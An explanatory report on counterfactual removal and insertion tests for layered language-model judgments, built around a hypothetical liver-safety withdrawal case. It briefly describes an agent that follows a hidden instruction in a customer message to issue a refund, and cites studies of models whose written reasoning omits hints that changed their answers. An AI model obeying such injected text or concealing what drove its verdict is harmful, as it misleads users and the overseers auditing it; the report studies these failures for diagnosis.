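# Testing whether a single piece of evidence changes a verdict by removing or adding it

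## The question the test answers and the judgments it is put to

A removal test checks whether one piece of evidence decided a verdict. An investigator takes the piece out of the record, runs the judgment again and compares the two verdicts. In an insertion test, the investigator adds a piece instead and makes the same comparison. Lawyers and statisticians have long reasoned this way. A newer use is to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, when they condense a long record in stages and return a conclusion.

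The running example in this report is a regulator that holds 1,000 reports on whether a medicine damages the liver. A language model summarises them ten at a time, which gives 100 summaries, and then summarises those ten at a time, which leaves 10. In a final call, a model reads the 10 and decides whether to withdraw the medicine, for a total of 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 model calls. Most of the reports are weak evidence, such as a raised liver enzyme or a tired patient on several prescriptions. One is a biopsy report that describes the injured tissue and rules out the usual other causes, and it may have determined the decision.

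The case is hypothetical, but real withdrawals often rest on evidence of this sort. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal (81 of the 462). For 330 of the 462 (71%), the best evidence before withdrawal was at the level of case reports, though that share was only 35% among products from 2000 to 2008. In June 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, announced Elsa, a language-model tool that can summarise adverse events for safety assessments. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* covers prompts that ask a model about a single case report one question at a time, such as whether the reaction got worse at a higher dose.

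### Items, judges and thresholds

An evidence item is one separable piece of the record, such as the report in the medicine case, a testimony or a single stated fact. The investigator chooses its size. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) allows anything from a whole document to a single word and mostly uses sentences. The size affects the answer because removing the whole biopsy report also removes the patient's age and list of prescriptions.

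A model judge is a language model that reads evidence or summaries and returns a verdict, here "withdraw" or "keep". A layered judgment is the whole process in which models summarise or judge items in groups, further layers combine the results, and a final judge gives the verdict. The verdict depends on the degree of support, meaning how strongly the material favours withdrawal, which one can picture as a number between 0 and 1. The threshold is the level of support at which the verdict changes. A regulator can write it into the judge's instructions ("withdraw if serious liver damage is more likely than not") or leave it implicit, in which case one can infer it only from the judge's behaviour. If the threshold is 0.5, the verdict is the same at a support of 0.51 as at 0.99.

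### How a rare item vanishes on the way up

The biopsy report is summarised twice before it reaches the final judge. If each summary keeps the finding with probability *r*, the finding reaches the judge with probability *r*², so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) gives a general model of this loss, in which retention depends on how many items each summary has to choose from. The paper also measures retention in the logs of AI research agents. When a web search returned ten results, the agent's next turn mentioned about 35% of them. At that rate, about one biopsy report in eight would survive two summaries. This figure is only an illustration, because an agent picking out useful search results has not been told to preserve the rest.

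That calculation treats all items alike, but a rare item is probably more likely than average to be left out. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), many summarising systems rely on how often a view recurs, which pushes less frequent views aside. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models of the 2025 generation summarise 100 court cases and compared the results with experts' summaries on a 26-item checklist. The best model's entries were right about 67% of the time but covered only 55% of what the experts had included. Omissions were worst for rare items such as settlements, even though the models were given the checklist definitions. Reading the documents in chunks and extracting the checklist items one by one raised coverage by 28 points on average. So a summariser that looks for listed items omits far less, provided the list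 includes the relevant item, such as "biopsy".

A summary sometimes keeps a fact but drops its qualifier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, asked models for a bearish, neutral or bullish view of a company, first from a section of its quarterly filing and then from a short summary of that section. The summaries changed the view for 31.5% of the filings, whereas rereading the original changed it for 7.0%. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing ones back restored the original view in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16 to 19% for adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts. This is an insertion test on a group of facts, and it suggests that the loss of caveats and comparisons was part of the cause.

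The final judge probably could not notice the gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested model judges on AI-written clinical notes, each paired with an intact version. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the versions apart when the change was added or altered content, and between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63 when it was a deleted fact. Judges that work from an intermediate record also judge somewhat differently from judges that see the originals. Across 24,000 judgments in Singh's *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), confining the judge to evidence extracted in an earlier call cut its agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points.

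### The counterfactual

The removal test checks whether the verdict would have been different without a given item if everything else stayed the same: the other 999 reports, the models, their instructions, and the way the reports are divided into groups of ten.

A model judge can return different verdicts on the same text, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Write *E* for the full record, *e* for the biopsy report and *v* for the original verdict. The effect of the item is

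effect(*e*) = P(*v* | *E*) − P(*v* | *E* without *e*),

where each P is the share of reruns that would end in *v*. The item is decisive if taking it out produces a flip, meaning a change in the verdict that most reruns give.

A piece of evidence can have a large effect on how often a verdict is reached without being decisive. Suppose removing the biopsy report lowers the share of reruns that end in "withdraw" from 99% to 60%. The effect is large, but "withdraw" is still the majority verdict, so the report is not decisive. If removing the report instead lowers the share from 52% to 48%, the report is decisive because the majority verdict changes, even though the effect is only about a tenth as large.

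If removing a biopsy report from a layered judgment doesn't change the verdict, the report may have carried little weight, or a first-layer summary may have already dropped it, so the final judge never saw it. Giving the report directly to the final judge helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Relevant, cited, influential, decisive

People who call an item "important" may mean any of four things.

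| Property | Question about the biopsy report | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Does it bear on whether the medicine damages the liver? | Read the report |
| Cited | Does the judge's written reasoning refer to it? | Read the reasoning |
| Influential | Does the probability of the verdict change without it? | Rerun many times with and without it |
| Decisive | Does the usual verdict change without it? | Compare the majority verdicts of those reruns |

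With two possible verdicts, every decisive item is also influential, because removing or adding it must lower the probability of the original verdict from above one half to below it. None of the other properties in the table guarantees another.

A relevant fact can support either the right or the wrong option. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital choosing a scanner supplier. One supplier passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are relevant, so a summary that keeps only one biases the choice even if it states nothing false. In the paper's tasks, a model's accuracy depended on the balance of the facts it received. It was 10 to 14% when the right option trailed by two facts and 96% when it led by four or more. Accuracy also depended on how widely held a fact appeared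 to be. When the misleading facts were the widely held ones, deleting the tags that listed who had stated each fact raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A model may therefore give too little weight to a single biopsy report that competes with a finding repeated in hundreds of reports.

A citation is a weak guide to which passage influenced a model's answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small model (7 billion parameters) questions with five numbered passages to cite. They then copied four words of the model's own answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one run, the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited his biography. After the edit, the answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that never mentions the actor. About one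 citation in seven moved this way on two of the three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, one in eleven on the third, and about one in thirty-four on web-based questions. Larger models may do better, but the experiment shows that a well-formed citation can point to a passage the answer did not depend on.

Evidence can also change a verdict without appearing in the judge's explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which hints changed models' answers but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) documents other judges that list the opposing evidence and still rule against it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that some verdicts stay the same even when an experimenter withholds the evidence altogether. A regulator who wants to know what influenced a verdict therefore has to change the record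 and see whether the verdict changes, because reading the judge's explanation isn't enough.

### Causing a verdict and supporting it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named the distinction between corroborative attribution, which means identifying sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which means identifying sources that led the model to produce it. They defined contributive attribution in terms of training data, the text from which a model learns. Under their definition, a source contributes if a model trained without it would have answered differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the material a model reads while answering, which is the version relevant here.

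The difference between contributing to a verdict and corroborating it is clearest when a model misreads something. Suppose the biopsy report concludes that the injury is not typical of drug damage, a summary omits the "not", and the judge orders a withdrawal. The report contributed to the verdict but does not corroborate it. A search for supporting evidence would miss the report, while a removal test could catch it. Conversely, three hundred reports of jaundice may all corroborate a withdrawal even though removing any single one would not change the verdict.

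Corroboration also does not depend on who reached the verdict. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would support an output if a different model had produced it. Contribution is specific to a particular model. If a removal test shows that the biopsy report was decisive, the result applies to one judge reading summaries that particular models wrote. Another judge might have ordered the withdrawal without the report.

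Worledge and colleagues also distinguish, within contributive attribution, between sources that change how well the model predicts an output and sources that change the content of the output. For a verdict, this is close to the difference between influential and decisive evidence.

### Where the method comes from

The oldest version of the test comes from the law, where courts ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this but-for test in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) to employers accused of firing workers for being gay or transgender. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the Court said to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The test has known failures, especially when either of two causes would have been enough alone, and the same failures occur when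 it is applied to items of evidence.

Courts also run insertion tests, though only hypothetically. When prosecutors have withheld evidence that favours the accused, judges ask what would have happened had the defence received it. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court opinion set the standard at a "reasonable probability" of a different result, meaning one large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. Ten years later, in *Kyles v. Whitley*, the Court made clear that the defendant need not show that an acquittal was more likely than not. In this report's terms, the withheld evidence must have a substantial effect but need not flip the verdict.

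Statisticians do something similar with leave-one-out checks. They drop one observation, repeat the calculation and see whether the estimate moves. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, trace the same idea through machine learning, where researchers have used it to value training data and to explain which input features drove a prediction. For a language model that gives response *R* to query *Q* after reading context *C*, they score each source *s* in the context as

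log P(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log P(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*).

The score is high if the response becomes much less likely without the source *s*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had named this problem context attribution earlier in 2024. Much of the work since then, including theirs and *AttriBoT*, aims to estimate such scores without a separate run for every source.

These scores measure influence, so finding out whether a piece of evidence flips the verdict takes a separate test. Layered judgments are also harder to trace. In the medicine case, the final judge's context contains ten summaries and no reports, so context attribution on that call could identify a summary but not the biopsy report. Connecting the verdict to the report requires rerunning part of the tree.

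Four things complicate the result of such a rerun. The first is the margin, the distance between the judge's support and the threshold. Removing a trivial report can change the verdict in a close case, while removing a strong one can leave it unchanged in a lopsided case. The second is random variation, which can change the verdict even when the evidence stays the same. The third is order, because models do not give equal weight to everything they read. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles lean towards the first one, and removing a report can move another into first place. The fourth is interaction between items. Removing one biopsy report can leave the verdict unchanged because a second remains, while two partial findings may sway the judge only when both are present.

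## Removing or adding one item and rerunning the layers

To run a removal test on a layered judgment, an investigator needs a saved record of the original run's reports, their grouping, the instructions and settings for each model call, and the text each call returned. The calls form a tree, with the first-layer summaries at the bottom and the final judge at the top. The investigator picks an item, a kind of change, the part of the tree to rerun, and the number of reruns, *n*. The steps below describe a path rerun, which regenerates only the calls the item can affect.

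1. Change the item in a copy of the record. Leave every other report in its original group, so that after a deletion the biopsy report's group has nine reports instead of ten.
2. List the calls whose input contains the item or a summary built on it. For the biopsy report these are one first-layer summary, one second-layer summary and the final verdict.
3. Run those calls from bottom to top. Pass each new summary to the call above it, and use the stored text for everything else. Record the verdict.
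4. Repeat step 3 until there are *n* verdicts.
5. Go back to the unchanged record and regenerate the same three calls *n* times. These are placebo reruns, which measure how often the verdict changes by itself.
6. Return the share of reruns that end in the original verdict with the change and without it, the difference between the two shares (the effect), and whether the majority verdict differs (a flip).

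Suppose the original verdict was "withdraw", and the judge returns it in 17 of 20 reruns with the biopsy report and in 4 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, and the verdict flips.

### What to put in the item's place

| Change | What stays the same | What a flip indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the report | The other 999 reports | The verdict needed the report, or reacted to a shorter record |
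| Replace it with neutral filler of equal length | The other reports, and the number and length of all reports | The verdict needed the report's content |
| Reverse its finding | All of that, plus the patient, the format and the fact that a biopsy took place | The verdict follows the direction of the finding |
| Insert a report | All the existing reports | The new report is enough to change the verdict, given the rest |

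Deleting an item is the simplest change, but it leaves cues, such as a gap in the numbering. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when they lack the passages needed for an answer, warns that a model could call a smaller set insufficient without reading it. Replacing the passage with an irrelevant one avoids this because the number of passages stays the same.

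Filler length did not matter in one direct comparison. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed conversations in which a model had received a task piece by piece. They replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to the length of the original. Across the same 264 conversations, scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one. However, a page of "Acknowledged" is odd enough that a summariser might mention it in the summary. Neutral filler is also hard to find in the medicine case. A report about a patient who took the medicine and had no liver trouble is itself evidence of safety, so a complaint about damaged packaging would be a better substitute.

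Another remedy is to delete a different item for comparison. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), models judged a claim after reading a feed of posts. The experimenters measured the change caused by removing the post that had moved the model most when read alone, then subtracted the change caused by removing a random other post. Both deletions shorten the feed by one post, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect of the shortening.

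Reversing the finding is a stronger intervention than deleting it, because it removes support for withdrawal and adds support for the other side. The verdict can therefore flip after a reversal even if it didn't depend on the original report. But if the verdict stays the same, that is good evidence that the finding had little weight or never reached the judge.

An investigator can also keep the words and change who appears to have written them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this a provenance swap. They cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user or a tool than when the same claim appeared in their own reasoning. Attributing the biopsy report to an anonymous caller instead of a hospital would test how much its source matters.

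Telling the judge to ignore the report is a poor substitute for removing it. In *Nothing to See Here* (2026), users told models to drop something from a document in progress. Readers could recover the dropped item from the finished document in 14.7% of cases, compared with 4.3% and 5.9% in two control conditions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A removal test shows whether the report was necessary for the verdict, given the other 999. An insertion test shows whether adding the report is enough to change the verdict, given the others. Removing the report from the full record and adding it to the remaining 999 compare the same two records, so both tests must give the same effect. The effects can differ when the tests compare different pairs of records.

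*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that disable or restore parts of a neural network, explains the difference with logic gates. To apply this to the medicine case, suppose the judge orders a withdrawal if either of two biopsy reports is present. Removing one report from the full record changes nothing, but adding one to a record with neither flips the verdict. If the judge needs both reports, removing either one flips the verdict, but adding one to a record with neither changes nothing. An investigator who runs only removal tests would therefore overlook both reports in the first case.

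Being enough "given the rest" is a weak form of sufficiency. *CoverSynth* (2026) uses a stricter form for test questions, in which evidence is sufficient if a reader can answer correctly from it alone. A biopsy report could change the verdict to withdrawal when the other evidence already favoured it, yet fail to persuade a judge who had read nothing else.

### How much of the tree to rerun

A path rerun takes three calls. A full rerun regenerates all 111. As long as the groups stay fixed, the other 99 first-layer summaries never contained the biopsy report, so rewriting them adds variation without adding any influence of the report. Write *S* for the stored text of the other branches. Then

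path effect = P(*v* | *E*, *S*) − P(*v* | *E* without *e*, *S*),

and the full-rerun effect is the average of the path effect over all the versions of *S* that the models might have written. The two can differ a lot. In the original run, another branch may have happened to keep a striking cluster of jaundice cases, which made the biopsy report unnecessary. In most other runs that cluster might drop out, and the biopsy report would decide the matter. A path rerun therefore suits a regulator who wants to explain one particular decision, and a full rerun suits one who wants to know how much the procedure generally depends on such reports.

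The narrowest option is to change only what the final judge reads, for example by cutting the sentence about the biopsy from a second-layer summary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use this approach to diagnose failures of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task step by step. They keep everything before a chosen decision fixed, edit the text the model reads at that point, and sample its decision repeatedly with and without the edit. They avoid full reruns because these are expensive and later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

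### Total and direct effects

Changes at the bottom and the top of the tree measure different effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out the standard definitions, given by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The total effect of a cause includes everything it alters on the way to the outcome. The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the intermediate steps are held fixed.

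By that definition, the biopsy report has no direct effect on the verdict, because the final judge reads only the summaries and holding them fixed fixes everything the judge sees. At the top layer, an investigator can measure the direct effect of the summary text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction for agents. Freezing an agent's situation and editing the history it reads gives the direct effect of that history, while measuring the total effect of an event requires restarting from before the event. They also note that an edited history may not fit the situation around it. If an investigator cut the biopsy sentence from one summary while another still mentioned "the biopsy-confirmed case", the judge would read a text that no real run would produce.

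Leaving an outdated summary in the middle of the path can remove most of the benefit of a change at the bottom. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service system of four chained model calls. They replaced the early outputs with better ones from a stronger model, then either reran the next call on the improved input or kept its old output. At the call that selects a tool, rerunning gave a better result in 491 of 500 tasks.

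Even rerunning the whole path may show only a small effect at the top for a large change at the bottom. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, showed one agent ten social-media comments about a political recall vote and passed its judgment down a chain of agents. By the third agent, more than half of the resulting shift in opinion had disappeared. The later agents had their own reading of the case, and the further an inherited opinion was from that reading, the more they discounted it. They largely discounted opinions given without reasons. A second-layer summariser that receives nine inconclusive summaries and one alarming one might similarly tone down the alarming one.

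### Causal Agent Replay

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) applies this kind of rerun to find which step caused an agent to fail. His example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the harm, but the mistake was the decision one step earlier.

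Shah writes a run as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*],

where *a*ₖ is the agent's action at step *k*, *o*ₖ is the result that comes back, and *y* is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. The model draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend on *s*ₖ, everything it has in front of it at that step. The investigator can make five kinds of change: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a result, edit the history, or switch to another model. The agent then continues from the changed step many times, which gives a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval. Removing an item from a judge's input is a case of editing the history.

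Redrawing an action can appear to have a large effect even though it leaves the evidence unchanged. Suppose an agent wrongly decides to issue a refund in 30% of runs, and take one of those runs. Redrawing the harmless order lookup also redraws every later step, including the decision, so 70% of the reruns end well and the lookup appears to have an effect of 70 percentage points. Redrawing the decision gives the same result. Redrawing the confirmation message shows no effect because the refund has already gone out.

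Shah's point-of-commitment rule resolves this by assigning the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, and redrawing the steps after it cannot fix the run.

A removal test that compares reruns with the recorded verdict can produce the same illusion. If the judge orders a withdrawal in 60% of path reruns on the unchanged record, deleting an irrelevant report about a rash would leave the rate at 60%, but compared with the single recorded "withdraw", the report would appear to have an effect of 40 points. Step 5 of the procedure prevents this by comparing against reruns in which the models had the same chance to vary.

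Chance is especially likely to distort experiments that start from failures, because a rerun can succeed even if nothing is replaced. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time with the "Acknowledged" filler and regenerated the replies after it. At most positions (57.6%), the replacement didn't change the score. But among 157 conversations that had failed a pass-or-fail task, 48.4% had at least one position where the replacement led to success. Some of those successes may have come from rerunning each conversation several times. When the researchers repeated the tests behind 60 of the largest effects twice more, 43 effects kept the same direction in all three runs.

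An investigator can also apply the commitment rule to the layers of a judgment by redrawing the verdict first, then the second-layer summary, then the first-layer summary. This works best when the final judge gives the same verdict on identical summaries. If the verdict varies, the rule stops at the final call and cannot reveal a summary that lost the evidence. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with a known cause, and in a three-step case it found the planted step. His measure is still of the total effect of a change, through everything that follows it. Isolating a direct effect would require the same random draws in both branches, which is difficult once their texts diverge. The rule also identifies only one step, so Shah adds a separate method for failures that several steps cause together.

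### Finding where the evidence was lost

With layers, combining two tests on the original run can show where information was lost. Bottom removal deletes the biopsy report and reruns the path. Top insertion leaves the ten original summaries unchanged and also gives the final judge the full report.

| | Top insertion flips the verdict | Top insertion does not flip it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottom removal flips the verdict** | The summaries distorted the report, so that it supported the wrong side | The report reached the judge and decided the verdict |
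| **Bottom removal does not flip it** | A summary lost the report or weakened it | The report was not decisive, whether or not it reached the judge |

The lower-left cell is the one a regulator should worry about. There, the verdict was "keep" and deleting the biopsy report doesn't change it, but the judge switches to "withdraw" after reading the report. To find which layer loses the finding, the investigator can give the report directly to the second-layer summariser. If the verdict flips, the first-layer summary lost the finding, and the second layer would have passed it on. If the verdict doesn't flip, the second layer drops or dilutes the finding even when it has the full text.

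Both tests can flip the verdict when a summary reverses a finding. For example, a summary might drop the "not" from "not typical of drug damage", leading the judge to order a withdrawal. Deleting the report removes the false support for withdrawal, while adding the original text supplies evidence that contradicts it, so either change can switch the verdict to "keep".

Interpreting the lower-right cell requires checking the summaries, because the result is the same whether a report arrived and made no difference or was lost and would have made none. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes a harmless loss of this kind in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from system logs. The software truncated long results before the model saw them. In one set of runs, truncation removed the faulty process from every listing, but the agent still named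 it 15 times out of 15 because it also appeared at the top of other tables. The agent needed a median of 76 tool calls instead of 53. In a larger log where the agent had no such alternative source, it found the fault in none of 5 runs with truncation and 3 of 6 without it.

Top insertion needs its own control, because any extra text can change an answer. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut paragraphs to a quarter of their sentences and looked at answers that went from right to wrong after evidence was lost. Putting deleted evidence back reversed 46% of these changes, while adding the same number of irrelevant sentences reversed 20%. For questions that got all their evidence back, the figures were 86% and 21%. So a flip after top insertion counts as evidence of loss only if filler of similar length produces far fewer flips.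 A full report is also more prominent than one line in a summary. Inserting a fair one-sentence version instead would show whether that prominence made the difference.

Researchers who work on the memory of AI assistants use the same logic. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares a model's accuracy in normal use with its accuracy when given the right stored notes, and again when given the original event. The shortfall from perfect accuracy then splits into three parts:

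1 − normal = (stored − normal) + (original − stored) + (1 − original).

The terms on the right are the losses from failing to find the notes, from writing poor notes, and from everything else, including the reader's own errors. A verdict on a medicine has no known correct answer, so the investigator can compare the probability of "withdraw" across the same conditions instead of accuracy.

Asking a model to read the whole run and find the fault works much less well. An early version of *MemDoctor* (2026), a tool for repairing such memories, did this on 215 failures. In 74% of cases, its first diagnosis placed the fault in the final answer. Its repairs recovered 32% of the failures on questions that weren't yes-or-no, about as many as answering again with step-by-step analysis (31%). A version that checked one stage at a time recovered 60%.

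All of these methods require the original reports. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that dropped the key fact while summarising in layers and then discarded the passage that contained it, so the fact was permanently lost and could not be reinserted.

### Traces that survive deletion

Deleting a report from the record leaves in place whatever models have already written from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant a secret code, let the system store a summary and then deleted the original message. A small model still produced the code in about two thirds of cases, and never did so in matched runs without the secret. The summary copied its sources word for word, so the result is weak evidence about looser summaries. Rebuilding every summary that had drawn on the message reduced recovery of the code to zero. *Deployment-Time Memorization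 in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that deleting only the original left the summaries about as revealing as no deletion at all, while rewriting them, removing them or putting in a redaction marker all worked. A path rerun rewrites the affected summaries, provided the investigator has a complete list of which summaries used which reports.

Mentions in other documents are harder to remove. The patient's doctor may have sent a follow-up letter that refers to the biopsy, the manufacturer may have filed a duplicate, and a review article may cite the case. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote long conversations around 456 secrets. Some messages stated each secret outright, and combinations of others implied it. After the researchers deleted the explicit statements and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining relevant records could still work out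 the secret in 85 to 99% of cases. The researchers had planted the clues, so the figure shows what can happen more than how often it does. No single clue revealed a secret, and breaking every combination took three further deletions on average.

The investigator has to decide whether to test the document or the finding. Removing the document shows whether the regulator's decision depended on receiving that report. Removing the finding means deleting every mention of it in the record and rerunning each affected path. With three mentions in separate branches, that takes seven calls instead of three. Neither test removes what a judge learned in training.

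### Whether a replay restores the original run

A rerun explains the original verdict only if it recreates the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points, using a fixed script in place of a model. Restarts from the same snapshot agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed, and restoring it removed every difference. Reruns can therefore agree with one another without matching the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

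Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. Even before this change, 66 runs matched on database changes and test results, so most of the mismatches were trivial differences in printed text. In four runs, however, the databases differed even though the outputs and test results matched.

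A layered judgment has less to restore, because each call only turns one text into another. Most of what must be restored is the stored text, instructions, model version and settings. But Shah notes that models running on a provider's servers can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, whereas a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed gives exactly the same output each time. Where exact repetition is impossible, Pakhomov and Nijkamp require only that the restored runs produce the same range of results as the original process, within a margin set in advance.

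For the medicine case, a quick first check is to rerun the final judge several times on the same ten stored summaries. If the original verdict was "withdraw" but only 1 of 20 reruns agrees, either that verdict was a rare result or the provider has since changed the model. In either case, a removal test would be little help in explaining why the original judge ruled as it did.

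## How the distance to the verdict's threshold decides what flips it

Whether removing an item flips the verdict depends on the item's weight and on how far the judge's support is from the threshold. The simplest model treats the items as independent and adds up their weights in log-odds. If *p* is the judge's support for withdrawal, its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, positive above that and negative below. A biopsy finding that is 2.5 times as likely when the medicine damages the liver as when it doesn't adds ln 2.5, or about 0.9, to the log-odds, whatever else the judge has read.

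Write *L* for the total log-odds, *t* for the threshold on the same scale and *w* for the weight of the item. The judge orders a withdrawal if *L* is above *t*. Without the item the total is *L* − *w*, so removal flips the verdict when

*L* − *t* and *L* − *w* − *t* have opposite signs.

If the original verdict was "withdraw", removing a report flips it only if the report's weight *w* exceeds the margin, *L* − *t*. A report that counts against withdrawal has a negative weight, so removing it only widens the margin.

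Here is an item of weight 0.9 in two different records:

| Total log-odds *L* | Support with the item | Support without it | Threshold at 0.5 (*t* = 0) | Threshold at 0.9 (*t* ≈ 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Flips to "keep" | "Keep" either way |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | "Withdraw" either way | Flips to "keep" |

The biopsy report multiplies the odds of liver damage by about 2.5 in both records. With the threshold at 0.5, it is decisive only in the close case. If a regulator demands 90% certainty, it is decisive only in the other record. Whether the report is decisive therefore depends on the threshold and the rest of the record, and can change when other reports arrive.

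Very light items can be decisive too. Suppose forty reports of tiredness weigh 0.05 each, or 2.0 together, and everything else in the record adds up to −1.98. The total is 0.02, so with *t* = 0 removing any one of the forty flips the verdict. A biopsy report eighteen times as heavy is not decisive in a record with a total of 3, because removing it still leaves 2.1.

An investigator should therefore report the change in log-odds as well as whether the verdict flipped. In the table, the change in log-odds is 0.9 in both rows, but the change in probability is 0.22 in one and 0.06 in the other, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. With the change in log-odds and the total, a reader can also work out what would happen under another threshold or after new reports come in. This requires a judge that states a probability. The share of reruns ending in "withdraw" can't replace that probability,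 because a judge without random variation would return "withdraw" every time whether the support was 0.60 or 0.95.

The addition holds only if items don't repeat or complete one another. Two biopsies of the same patient would not weigh 1.8.

### Support, opposition and the flip margin

Two records with the same total can differ in how much evidence cancelled out on the way to it. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, take a model that turns a case into a score and split the score's distance from the threshold into signed terms, one for each feature or group of features. The positive terms add up to the support *S*⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to the opposition *S*⁻. The total mass of evidence is *M* = *S*⁺ + *S*⁻, and the conflict is *C* = 2 min(*S*⁺, *S*⁻) / *M*, which runs from 0 when all the evidence points one way to 1 when the two sides balance. Their theorem gives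 the evidence flip margin as

|*S*⁺ − *S*⁻| / 2 = *M*(1 − *C*) / 2.

The flip margin is half the gap between the two sides because it measures evidence that moves from the winning side to the losing side. Moving an amount *u* takes *u* from one total and adds it to the other, which closes the gap by 2*u*. Suppose the support for withdrawal is 3.2 and the opposition is 2.8. The gap is 0.4 and the flip margin is 0.2. Deleting a report takes weight from the winning side without adding it to the losing side, so the report must weigh more than 0.4 to flip the verdict. Reversing a report's finding moves its weight to the other side, so a weight above 0.2 is enough if the reversed finding weighs as much as the original. This is why, as warned earlier, a reversal can flip a verdict that would have survived a deletion.

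A companion theorem shows that the verdict can't flip if the changes to the individual terms, added up without regard to sign, come to less than the gap. This is why conflict within a record matters even when the gap is the same. A record with support of 3 and no opposition has a gap of 3, and so does one with support of 20 and opposition of 17. If the judge misjudges every term by 10%, the errors in the first record add up to at most 0.3, far too little to flip the verdict. In the second they can reach 3.7, which is enough if they all push against the verdict.

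These results are exact, but they rest on assumptions that a language model reading reports rarely meets. The terms must add up to the full distance from the threshold, and the model must stay fixed. Different ways of splitting a score also give different terms, and so a different conflict. Opoku and Banahene add that the terms are not causal effects. Removing the biopsy report may change how the judge reads the remaining reports, which only a rerun can reveal. Conflict also doesn't reliably mark bad verdicts. It helped predict errors on several of their datasets, but on some financial ones the confident cases with little conflict were riskier.

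### Close verdicts in model judges

Judges that return a probability can be used to check whether close verdicts flip more easily. Typed decision models are mostly language models adapted to give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight of these models two answers to the same question and asked which was better. They then made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, attaching an invented citation to one, or stating that 90% of people preferred the worse one.

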